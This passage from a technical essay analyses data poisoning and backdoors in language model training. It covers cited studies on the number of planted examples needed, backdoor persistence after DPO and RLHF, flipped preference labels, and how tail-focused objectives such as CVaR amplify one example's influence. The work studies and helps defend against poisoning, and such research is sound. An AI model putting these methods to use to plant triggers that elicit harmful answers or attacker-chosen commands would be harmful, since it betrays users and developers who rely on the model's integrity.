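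A likely reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what the model learns about it. This doesn't apply to attacks without a trigger. If someone wants a model to refuse harmless requests in general, every clean example of a helpful answer works against the attack, so the attacker's share of the data should matter. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) review a supporting proof in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. It shows that an attacker who wants to steer a model's whole behaviour by adding preference pairs needs a number of pairs that grows in proportion to the dataset.

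Souly and colleagues found the near-constant count in tests of fairly simple backdoors, which made models produce gibberish, switch languages or comply with harmful requests. They acknowledge that more complicated behaviour may need more examples, and the largest model they trained from scratch is small by current standards. They did not measure how many examples it takes to cause general over-refusal or to displace real failures from the extreme examples that get extra weight.

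These results suggest that 20 planted examples in the set of 10,000 safety examples could well be too few to install a backdoor under ordinary training, but not by a wide margin. A moderate reduction in the number needed could make the attack work.

### What survives later training

A backdoor that works straight after poisoning may not last until release. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-Turbo models with the German backdoor and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in Pythia-6.9B, an open model that they had poisoned during pretraining.

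Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a backdoor that lasted much better. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Each model then went through clean fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning to become an agent that carries out tasks by running computer commands. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without using a separate reward model. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker.

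Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. When the trigger was ordinary text that might appear in a user's own request, the final success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks.

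A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, over 200 times the roughly 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the largest model still sometimes produced the command when the share fell to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 against an attacker who poisons more than one stage of post-training. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough for the trigger to produce harmful answers more than 90% of the time. That count is in the same range as those in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

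Clean DPO, or clean RLHF with PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), then suppressed the backdoor without removing it. The success rate fell close to zero in all four models, but poisoned preference labels could bring the behaviour back. The table shows results for the smallest Qwen3 model after DPO.

| Fine-tuning refusals poisoned | DPO preference pairs flipped | Attack success rate |
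|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The second and third rows use different numbers of poisoned examples, although Sanderson and colleagues describe them as two ways to use the same budget of 1.5%. The percentages refer to different datasets, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples. The rows still show that a small amount of poison in fine-tuning, which has no visible effect by itself, can strengthen a later attack.

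With PPO, the two attacks depended on each other more heavily. Corrupting 5% of the reward model's comparisons or poisoning 2% of the refusals had almost no effect alone. Together they largely succeeded in the larger models, while the smallest resisted even when 10% of the comparisons were corrupt. A developer who tests each stage separately could conclude that both are safe.

These studies reached different results on whether clean training removes a backdoor, possibly because their clean data covered different things. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data trained the model to avoid harmful answers, which directly opposes the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues' corrective examples also targeted the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues trained their agents on ordinary computer tasks and general safety preferences, which may have had little bearing on the planted command. This explanation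 is a guess, because the studies also differed in model size and the form of the poisoned text.

### Flipped preference labels

An attacker who can only change labels has less freedom than one who can write examples. Yang and colleagues worked out how much a label-only attacker can affect DPO in a simplified model, where a fixed list of numerical features describes each answer and training adjusts only the weights on those features.

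Training stops when the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment, is zero. Suppose the attacker wants training to stop at some other model, and let g be the gradient of the clean training objective at that target. The flipped labels have to cancel it:

g + (sum of the shifts from all flipped labels) = 0

In this simplified model, flipping a label always shifts the gradient by the same amount, whatever stage training has reached. Each shift has a length of at most 2β, where β is a DPO setting that controls how strongly the preferences count. The attacker therefore needs at least

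|g| / (2β)

flips. If |g| is 10 and β is 0.1, the minimum is 50. The real number may be much higher, because the available shifts may point in different directions and partly cancel one another. Yang and colleagues use this geometry to derive conditions under which no set of K flips can reach the target.

Extra weight would lower the minimum number of flips. If a training method multiplied the weight of some pairs by 10 and kept it there, flipping one of them could shift the gradient by up to 20β, and the minimum in the example would fall from 50 to 5. This assumes |g| stays constant, but reweighting the clean data would change it. Even with a lower minimum, an attack with so few flips may not exist.

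Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They chose 7 labels among 50 pairs and defined the attacker's target as the result of flipping them. Both methods found the same 7 labels, and the resulting model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the target. In a larger test with 10 flips among 401 pairs, the search worked better when the pairs differed more from one another. Because the researchers built each target from a known set of flips, the experiments show that an attacker can find the right labels efficiently, but not that 7 or 10 flips would be enough to reach a goal that a real attacker cares about.

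Preference training may be an especially weak point. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum number of training examples an attacker would have to corrupt to change a model's output, and finds supervised fine-tuning substantially more secure than DPO by this measure. Researchers are also developing versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of flipped preference labels, as in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

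### Would tail emphasis lower the count?

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how the tail fraction affects the number of poisoned examples needed to compromise a language model.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, come close to testing how poisoning affects training that gives rare examples extra weight. Their version of DPO can include the weighting of group DRO, and they tested it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after flipping between 10% and 40% of the preferences. Accuracy fell as the share of flipped labels rose, for their method and for the alternatives. But they switched off the group weighting for this test, and even 10% is far more than the small number of planted examples considered here.

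The closest theory comes from Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. They study a system that learns from comparisons and tries to maximise the CVaR of its rewards at a tail fraction α. An attacker flips up to C of the K comparisons. Ni and Lai prove that the total shortfall from the best possible performance grows no faster than about

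(d/κ) × √(K/α) + (d/κ) × C/α

where d is the number of features that determine the reward and κ reflects how reliably the comparisons reveal differences in quality. The first term is the cost of learning from limited data, and the second is the cost of the attack. Reducing α from 100% to 1% multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100.

This matches the hundredfold weight that CVaR allows at that tail fraction. It is an upper limit on the damage, and the actual damage could be much smaller. Ni and Lai's experiments used a toy problem with nine options and four outcomes and kept α at 20%, so they did not test how damage changes with α.

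Souly and colleagues' results contain two indirect clues about the effect of extra weight, and they point in different directions. The first concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. When the researchers raised it sixteenfold in the German task, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Extra weight also enlarges the adjustment that an example causes. If it had the same effect as a higher learning rate, and the trend continued, a hundredfold weight would reduce the number needed from 90 to about seven. The comparison is loose because a higher learning rate also enlarges the effect of clean examples.

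The second clue suggests that tail emphasis would only modestly reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. When Souly and colleagues packed poisoned examples more densely into each batch, Pythia needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that a model must train on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps. If so, one example with a weight of 100 can't replace 100 examples spread over many steps.

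An experiment could settle this by finding the number of poisoned examples at which the attack success rate passes 80%, both under ordinary training and with tail fractions such as 30%, 10%, 3% and 1%. It would need many repeats near each threshold, because the random seed mattered so much in *SilentCall*. It would also need to keep the typical size of the adjustments equal across methods, or a change in the effective learning rate could look like an effect of tail emphasis. For comparison, another set of runs could give the same extra weights to randomly chosen examples.

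The researchers would have to record how much weight the poisoned examples receive at each step. A poisoned example that has left the tail can return to it if training passes over the data several times and the model begins to forget the example, because the example's loss then rises again. Ordinary training has no such mechanism for renewing a fading backdoor.

Researchers would need to measure more than attack success on triggered prompts. In *SilentCall*, benign data suppressed the backdoor when the trigger was absent. Of 36 successfully poisoned models trained on at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts. Tail emphasis takes weight away from easy benign examples, so it might make a backdoor both easier to install and easier to notice. To detect the other kinds of attack, researchers would have to measure refusals of harmless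 requests and losses on a clean set of severe cases that the attacker could not alter. They would also have to repeat these measurements after later training stages, because Sanderson and colleagues showed that a backdoor can look harmless until another stage reactivates it.

Much of the code and data needed to test how few planted examples are enough already exists. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes language models trained with CVaR and group DRO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset with three severity levels for harmful answers. The same code could train models on copies of the data with different numbers of planted examples.

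## How far one planted example can move a tail average

Until someone runs an experiment that varies the tail fraction, the best guide to what extra weight does for an attacker is the influence function, which estimates the effect of a single planted example. It applies most easily to a measured risk, such as the CVaR that a developer computes for a model. With more work, it also applies to the parameters of a model trained to minimise that risk. An extreme loss can raise the measured CVaR without limit, but its effect on the trained model depends mostly on whether the example is in the tail and on the direction of its gradient.

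### Influence on the measured risk

Let T(F) be the value of a measure, such as the mean, when losses follow the distribution F. Replace a small share ε of the data with a single loss value, z. The influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced in 1974 and which Martin and Zhang apply to tail averages in *Nonparametric versus parametric expected shortfall*, is the rate at which the measure responds:

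IF(z) = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + ε at z) − T(F)] / ε

Adding one example to a set of N makes ε equal to 1/(N + 1), so the measure moves by about IF(z)/(N + 1).

The mean is the easiest case. After the replacement it equals (1 − ε) × mean + εz, which differs from the old mean by ε(z − mean). Dividing by ε gives

IF(z) = z − mean

For the VaR, suppose z is above the threshold. The planted share ε now takes up part of the tail, which can hold only a fraction α of the data, so a share of about ε(1 − α) of the clean losses has to drop out. If f is the density of losses at the threshold, the threshold must rise by ε(1 − α)/f to exclude them. If z is below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly instead. The influence function therefore takes only two values:

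IF(z) = (1 − α)/f if z is above the VaR, and −α/f if z is below it

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the CVaR as the minimum over t of t + E[(L − t)₊]/α. At a minimum, a tiny change in t has no first-order effect, so t can stay at the VaR while the data change. The replacement adds ε(z − VaR)₊/α and removes ε × E[(L − VaR)₊]/α. Since E[(L − VaR)₊]/α equals CVaR − VaR, the result is

IF(z) = (z − VaR)₊/α − (CVaR − VaR)

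Above the threshold this is a straight line with slope 1/α, so it has no upper limit. In the set of 10,000 safety examples with a 1% tail fraction, the VaR is 4.61, the CVaR is 5.61 and the slope is 100. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds one loss to that set.

| Added loss | Change in the mean | Change in the VaR | Change in the CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.0002 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
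| 5 | +0.0004 | +0.0099 | +0.0038 |
| 10 | +0.0009 | +0.0099 | +0.054 |
| 20 | +0.0019 | +0.0099 | +0.154 |
| 100 | +0.0099 | +0.0099 | +0.954 |

Adding one example with a loss of 20 moves the CVaR about 80 times as much as it moves the mean. The ratio is about 10 for a loss of 5 and approaches 100 as the loss grows. An attacker using a single example needs a loss of about 565 to double the CVaR and about 10,000 to double the mean.

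The effect of one added example on the VaR is bounded but not always small. An added loss of 5 moves the VaR more than twice as far as the CVaR. The VaR would move even further if few losses lay near the threshold, because f would be small.

Exponential tilting is more sensitive than the CVaR to very large losses because its influence function grows exponentially with the loss. With a tilt of 0.5, adding one loss of 20 raises the tilted average from 1.39 to 2.87, an increase nearly ten times the change in the CVaR.

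Martin and Zhang, among others, consider the CVaR's sensitivity to large losses an advantage. They object to the jump in the VaR's influence at the threshold, because a tiny change in one loss shouldn't abruptly change the estimated risk. They also mention an argument for measures whose influence rises faster than linearly. For safety data, their case is reasonable only if the losses are genuine.

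### The choice of estimator

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) show the same contrast with real financial data in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*. They took 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives and computed both measures for the worst 1%. The VaR was $8.887 million and the CVaR $9.291 million. They then added one more observation and varied its size. Large losses hardly changed the VaR, but the CVaR kept rising as the added loss grew. By the formula above, one extra loss of $20 million raises the CVaR by about $1.1 million, or 12%, partly because the tail contains only ten scenarios.

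Cont and colleagues' main point is that sensitivity depends on the estimation method as well as the measure. An analyst can compute the VaR or CVaR directly from the observed losses, or fit a standard curve to all the data and estimate the tail from that curve. The researchers derived the influence function for each combination of measure and method. The table shows how it grows with the size of the added loss.

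| Estimation method | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the observed losses | Bounded | Linear |
| Fitting a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially | Linear | Linear |
| Fitting a normal distribution | Quadratic | Quadratic |

Fitting a curve removes the VaR's protection. With a normal distribution, for example, the estimate is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, which depends on squared values, so one extreme observation stretches the whole curve and moves the threshold. Martin and Zhang also found that an unusually large gain can increase a fitted estimate of risk almost as much as an equally large loss. A safety team might fit a curve when it has too few severe failures to average directly, and one planted example could then distort its estimate even more.

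These formulas describe an infinitesimal change to a very large dataset, but Cont and colleagues found that they also work well for samples of realistic size. The exception is the VaR computed directly from the data, which is a single loss in the ranked list and may not change when an observation is added.

Cont and colleagues also give a formula for every measure that weights losses by rank. The slope of the measure's influence function at z is the weight it gives to a loss at z's rank. The slope is 1 for the mean and 1/α in the tail for the CVaR. It never exceeds 2 for the linear weights that Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance can use. With those weights, the influence is still unbounded, but it rises 50 times more slowly than the CVaR's at a 1% tail fraction.

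A gentler slope doesn't make such a measure robust in the strict sense, which requires that a small change in the distribution of losses change the estimate only slightly. Cont and colleagues prove that no rank-weighted average is robust in this sense if it always gives worse losses at least as much weight as milder ones, and Shapiro and Li extend this result to a broader class of measures. Averaging only the part of the tail below a second cut-off is robust, but it ignores the worst losses.

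### From the measured risk to the trained model

An attacker usually wants to change what a model does, and a distorted risk estimate is at most a means to that end. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derive the influence of one example on a model trained to minimise the CVaR. Two conditions hold at the trained model:

- the average gradient over the tail is zero, so no small change to the parameters reduces the CVaR;
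- exactly a fraction α of the losses exceed the threshold.

Replacing a share ε of the data with one planted example z disturbs both conditions, and the parameters and the threshold have to move together to restore them. Write θ′ and t′ for the rates at which they move, and g(z) for the gradient of the planted example's loss. Let m be the average gradient of the examples whose losses are exactly at the threshold. The symbol 1{z in tail} equals 1 if the planted loss exceeds the VaR and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the second condition gives

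t′ = (1{z in tail} − α)/f + mᵀθ′

The first term is the VaR's influence function from before. The second arises because a change in the parameters changes everyone's losses, including those at the threshold. Differentiating the first condition gives

Aθ′ − (f/α) m t′ = −(1/α) 1{z in tail} g(z)

where A is the rate at which the tail's average gradient changes with the parameters when the threshold stays fixed. Substituting the expression for t′ and collecting terms leaves the influence on the parameters:

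θ′ = −H⁻¹ (1/α) [1{z in tail}(g(z) − m) + αm]

Here H = A − (f/α)mmᵀ is the Hessian of the CVaR objective, the matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the objective curves in each direction. Multiplying a push on the parameters by H⁻¹ gives the resulting movement, which is large in directions where the objective is nearly flat.

Counting places in the tail explains the expression in square brackets. A 1% tail has 100 places in a set of 10,000, and adding one example increases this to 100.01. If the planted example takes one place, 99.01 remain for genuine examples, so 0.99 of a genuine example drops out at the threshold. The total gradient of the tail then changes by g(z) − 0.99m, or (g(z) − m) + 0.01m. If the planted example is too easy to enter the tail, the tail only gains 0.01 of a genuine example, which adds 0.01m to the total gradient.

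Under ordinary training, the corresponding influence is −H₀⁻¹g(z), where H₀ is the Hessian of the average loss. Suppose a model has one parameter, both Hessians equal 1, m is zero and the planted gradient is −1. One planted example then moves the parameter by 0.0001 under ordinary training and by 0.01 under CVaR training.

The true ratio may not be exactly 100, because the two objectives curve differently. H is the average curvature of the losses in the tail plus a term for examples that enter or leave the tail as the model changes. That term is never negative, so it makes the parameters harder to move.

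### What the planted example has to do

A planted example needs a loss above the threshold to have much influence. A loss far above the threshold adds less influence than its effect on the measured CVaR suggests. An example with a loss of 4.62 barely changes the measured CVaR, but it counts fully as part of the tail and gets the full weight of 100 in training.

Once an example is in the tail, raising its loss further increases its influence only if the gradient gets longer. Language models usually train with cross-entropy, the loss −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct choice. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score that the model gives the correct choice has size 1 − p. At a loss of 5, p is 0.7% and the size is already 0.993, so raising the loss to 20 increases the size by less than 1%. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters also depends on the example's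 content, but a higher loss alone adds little. Under chi-square DRO or exponential tilting, by contrast, the example's weight keeps rising with its loss.

The planted gradient also has to point in a useful direction. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines the influence of a training example on a behaviour as the extent to which changing the example's weight changes that behaviour. The behaviour can be any differentiable function φ of the parameters, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer to a triggered prompt. For one planted example in the tail, the change in φ is approximately

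−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ (g(z) − m) / (αN)

ignoring the small αm term. If ∇φ is at right angles to H⁻¹(g(z) − m), the example has no first-order effect on the behaviour, whatever its weight.

This expression suggests that some of an attacker's goals are easier to achieve than others. Suppose the genuine examples at the threshold push the model towards refusal. A planted example of an unnecessary refusal may push in much the same direction as the genuine example it displaces, so g(z) and m partly cancel. A planted harmful answer pushes the opposite way. If its gradient were exactly −m, then g(z) − m would be −2m, and the attacker would gain as much from displacing the genuine example as from adding the planted one. For a backdoor, m probably cancels almost none of the part of g(z) that links the trigger to the attacker's chosen behaviour, since genuine examples don't contain the trigger.

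The threshold can also be a source of instability. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that its influence function grows without limit as the density of losses near it approaches zero. If a gap separates moderate failures from severe ones and the threshold falls in the gap, a tiny amount of contamination can make it jump. The parameters don't necessarily jump too, because the division by the density cancels out of their formula. But with such a gap, the formula holds only for a very small amount of contamination, because examples from the far side may have quite different gradients.

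They also construct a case in which a single observation changes which of two models has the lower CVaR, even though one model is clearly better in the full population. The losses in this case are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite. The probability of such a reversal shrinks as the dataset grows, but only as a power of its size. The exponential losses in the safety example have much lighter tails, and real safety losses could resemble either kind.

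### Bounded losses and clipped gradients

A developer could limit the damage from extreme values by using a loss that never exceeds some maximum B. Mansouri (2026) calculates the exact effect in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*. Changing one example out of N can alter the measured CVaR by at most

B × min{1, 1/(αN)}

The proof uses the fact that CVaR is the largest weighted average of the losses in which no example gets more than 1/α times its normal share of the weight. Changing one loss by at most B changes any such average by at most B/(αN), so CVaR changes by at most that much too. The change reaches this limit when every loss is zero and the attacker changes one of them to B.

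With B = 20, one altered example can change the CVaR of the safety set by at most 0.2, compared with 0.002 for the mean. The bound limits the absolute damage, but the maximum effect on the CVaR is still a hundred times that on the mean. Mansouri was studying differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a trained model reveals almost nothing about whether a particular record was in its data. The noise must grow with the largest effect one record can have. Mansouri proves that the extra error from privacy in CVaR learning must grow in proportion to 1/α, including for a class of convex problems with bounded losses and bounded gradients.

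During training, a hard cap on the loss also stops the model from learning from any example whose loss exceeds the cap, whether the example is planted or a genuine extreme failure. Small changes to the model no longer change the example's capped loss, so its gradient is zero.

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit C. If a trainer clips each example's gradient before weighting it, one planted example can contribute at most C/100 to the average gradient under CVaR training with a 1% tail, which averages over 100 examples, and at most C/10,000 under ordinary training, which averages over all 10,000. This prevents one example with an exceptionally long gradient from dominating the update. But if the 100 tail examples all have gradients of similar length, each contributes about a hundredth of the average gradient with or without clipping. Trainers of language models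 commonly clip the combined gradient of a whole batch instead, which scales every example in it by the same factor and so doesn't change the attacker's share. Neither method changes the direction of the planted gradient.

### When the model learns the planted example

The influence function assumes an infinitesimal amount of planted data, too little for the model to start fitting it. A real planted example with 100 times its normal weight can leave the tail as the model learns it, and CVaR training then no longer updates the model on it.

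This limits the attack. If the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the planted answer, a threshold of 4.61 corresponds to a probability of 1%. CVaR training would raise the planted answer to about that probability, after which the extra weight would shift to other examples. It would raise the probability to 90% only if the threshold fell to about 0.1, which would require the model to do well on nearly all the genuine examples too. In practice, the probability can exceed this limit because updates can overshoot, several planted examples can reinforce one another, and many trainers combine a tail objective with an ordinary one. Still, a pure CVaR objective helps an attacker most when the genuine tail is easy to learn.

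Large networks pose a different problem for the theory because they can often fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018) reported in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that giving examples extra weight affects a network early in training, but that this effect fades over repeated passes through the data if the network can separate the classes completely.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explain the fading in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared-error loss, each update adds a combination of the input vectors to the parameters, and the example weights affect only the proportions. The parameters therefore always equal the starting point plus some combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such point fits every example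 perfectly. Any weighting scheme that brings the training error to zero must end there, even if the weights change at every step. CVaR training meets this condition if the CVaR reaches zero, since the average loss can't exceed the CVaR.

Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with six images of handwritten digits, on which ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all led to the same linear model. They also prove a version for extremely wide neural networks, but it requires every example's weight to settle at a value above zero. CVaR training doesn't meet that requirement while it gives zero weight to examples outside the tail.

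When the effect of the weighting fades, the attacker loses only the extra influence it gave the planted example. A network that fits every training example still fits the planted one, and it ends up close to the model that ordinary training would have produced from the same poisoned data.

Even this loss depends on training long enough. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Under ordinary training, the network learned to tell the two common classes apart by step 40 but did not distinguish the two rare ones until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. Their mathematical model reaches the same end state with or without the weights, but it learns the rare classes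 sooner with them. If planted examples belonged to a rare class, the network would presumably learn them sooner too.

Regularisation can also preserve the effect of weights. Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameters restored some of that effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. According to Zhai and colleagues, the regularisation must be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that regularisation was also necessary in experiments with DRO and cross-entropy loss. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones, and studies a case where the weights remain effective because the trainer refits only the last layer.

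Giving extra weight to rare, extreme examples helps with genuine failures only if the developer stops training early, regularises strongly or trains few parameters. These choices also preserve the extra influence that the weighting gives a planted example.

### Influence estimates in language models

Influence formulas assume that training has reached a minimum where the objective curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually violate this assumption, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence*. Developers rarely train them to convergence, and their objectives are often flat or curve downwards in some directions. The formulas also require inverting the Hessian, which takes too much memory and computing power for a large language model, so researchers approximate the inverse.

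The usual mathematical fixes change what the formula measures. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets the result as how the trained model responds to extra weight on an example, not as a prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without it. That response is the more relevant quantity for training that emphasises the tail. But both this paper and Sindlinger and colleagues normalise the gradients so that examples with very long gradients don't dominate the ranking. Normalised scores can help find examples that push a model in a particular direction, but they can't show how far one heavily weighted example moves it.

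Influence estimates have had mixed results in tests on neural networks. *IMU* (2025) summarises experiments by Basu and colleagues in which the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining, and their accuracy depended on the network's architecture, depth, width and regularisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the linear approximation can fail when retraining would change the parameters a lot. A weight of 100 makes such a failure more likely, so the hundredfold ratio is least reliable for the powerful attacks that matter most.

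Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the right training examples in language models. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained others on the same text without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They selected test questions that only the model trained on the full text answered correctly, and checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences were ones they had removed.

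With the largest dataset, the best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 51% for two other constructions and only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35% on one collection of text and 26% on Wikipedia. A standard keyword search found the reflexive pronouns perfectly but did worse than influence functions on most of the other tasks. Many of the remaining high-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, 66% of the top ten for Wikipedia facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected.

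These models are small, and the researchers trained each of them only once. The second limitation matters because the same data can produce different models, depending on the random starting point and the order of the examples. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) warns that an example may look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting the whole range of outcomes across runs, since some examples change this range drastically without necessarily changing the average. If a planted example installed a backdoor in only some runs, an estimate of its average influence could miss the danger.

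Influence estimates seem to be more useful for defence when they account for randomness. Panda and colleagues' method does this within a single training run. They report that it reliably detected poisoned examples in the instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B that steer a model's opinions.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes Infusion, an attack that uses influence functions to select existing training examples and alter them slightly. It changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and in language models the effects faded with longer training. Simpler attacks may still work on language models, because someone who plants an explicit harmful answer after a trigger already knows roughly which way it will push the model and doesn't need to estimate its influence.

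## How many planted examples take over the tail

Influence functions describe the effect of a tiny amount of planted data. For larger amounts, statisticians use the breakdown point, the smallest contamination share that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. If losses can grow without limit, one planted example is enough to do this to the CVaR, which gives it the lowest possible breakdown point. When losses have a maximum, an attacker has to take over a large part of the tail, and the number of examples needed depends on the tail fraction and the dataset size.

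### When one example is enough

In 1983, David Donoho and Peter Huber defined two versions of the breakdown point for finite samples. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) describes both. In the first, the attacker adds k examples to N clean ones, and the breakdown point is the smallest share k/(N + k) that can move the estimate beyond any bound. In the second, the attacker replaces k of the N examples, and the share is k/N. The limiting breakdown point is the value these shares approach as N grows.

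If the N clean losses add up to S, one added loss z changes the mean to (S + z)/(N + 1). The attacker can make this as large as they like by raising z, so the breakdown point of the mean is 1/(N + 1), or 1 in 10,001 for the set of 10,000 safety examples, and it approaches zero as N grows. The CVaR averages the worst losses, so it can't be lower than the mean, and the same single example can make it as large as the attacker likes too.

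The VaR holds out much longer. As long as the planted examples don't fill the whole tail, the threshold can't rise above the highest genuine loss. To push it up without limit, the attacker needs a share of the data greater than α:

k/(N + k) > α, which means k > αN/(1 − α)

With 10,000 clean examples and a 1% tail fraction, the right-hand side is 101.01, so the attacker needs 102 examples.

An attacker could also lower the VaR by adding very easy examples. The VaR reaches the lowest possible loss only when these make up a share 1 − α of the data, which would take 990,000 of them. The limiting breakdown point of the VaR is therefore the smaller of α and 1 − α, as *When large n is not enough* (2015) explains for quantiles in general. Adding only 10,000 easy examples would still dilute the 1% tail, which would then include the worst 200 genuine examples instead of the worst 100, and lower the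 VaR from 4.61 to 3.91.

### What coherence offers, and why it rules out robustness

The CVaR's fragility comes with properties that many people want. In 1999 Philippe Artzner and three colleagues proposed that a sound measure of risk should be coherent, which means that it meets four conditions:

- if one set of losses is at least as high as another in every case, its risk is at least as high;
- adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk;
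- multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number;
- the risk of two sources of loss together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

The last condition is subadditivity, and the VaR can violate it. Suppose an AI agent uses two tools that fail independently, each causing a loss of 100 in 0.8% of tasks and no loss otherwise. At a tail fraction of 1%, each tool has a VaR of zero. But at least one tool fails in about 1.6% of tasks, so the VaR of the two together is 100. A team that checked only the VaR of each tool separately would find no risk. The CVaR is 80 for each tool and about 101 for both, well below the sum of 160.

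Coherence also helps with optimisation. The third and fourth conditions together make a measure convex, so the risk of a blend of two sets of losses is never more than the same blend of their risks. If each example's loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, the CVaR is convex too, and every local minimum is also a global one. This advantage is smaller for language models, whose losses are not convex. Financial regulators have not settled on one measure. According to Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures*, the EU's rules for insurers use the VaR, the Swiss rules use the CVaR, and the Basel IV rules for banks use both.

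Shapiro and Li give a short argument that a measure can't have all these properties and also resist contamination. They start from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, the minimum over t of t + E[(L − t)₊]/α.

1. For a fixed t, this expression is an average over the data. If someone mixes two datasets, its value for the mixture is the same mixture of its two separate values.
2. The CVaR uses the best t for the data. A mixture has to share one t, whereas each dataset alone can use its own. The CVaR of the mixture is therefore at least as high as the mixture of the two CVaRs. Mathematicians call this property concavity.
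3. Let the second dataset consist of a single loss z, whose CVaR is simply z, and give it a share ε of the mixture.

The result is

CVaR of the contaminated data ≥ (1 − ε) × CVaR of the clean data + εz

However small ε is, the right-hand side grows without limit as z grows.

The argument extends to every coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of the losses. Under a mild technical condition, any such measure is the largest value in a family of rank-weighted averages that give worse losses at least as much weight as milder ones. Each average is concave and satisfies the inequality, so the largest does too. The inequality can fail for the VaR because the VaR isn't concave. If every clean loss is 0 and an attacker gives 0.5% of the data a loss of 1, the inequality would require the 1% VaR to be at least 0.005, but it is still 0.

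One response is to give up subadditivity. Cont and colleagues lean this way. They cite research that found VaR to be subadditive in most practical applications, and other work showing that spreading money across several risks can increase the danger when losses are extremely heavy-tailed, which would make subadditivity the wrong requirement.

But the VaR is robust as a measurement, and may not be once someone trains a model to minimise it. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, studied investors who choose the best position according to a slightly inaccurate model of the world. In many simple problems, the position that minimises the VaR can have a real risk far from what the investor expected, while the position that minimises the CVaR generally has a risk close to what was expected. The likely reason is that an optimiser can let the worst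 1% of cases become arbitrarily bad without raising the VaR, which then jumps if those cases turn out to be 1.1% of the total.

Cont and colleagues also suggest abandoning measures that depend only on the distribution of losses. This seems the more promising response for safety data. These measures treat a planted example and a genuine one identically if they have the same loss, even though a developer may know where each came from.

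### Degrees of robustness

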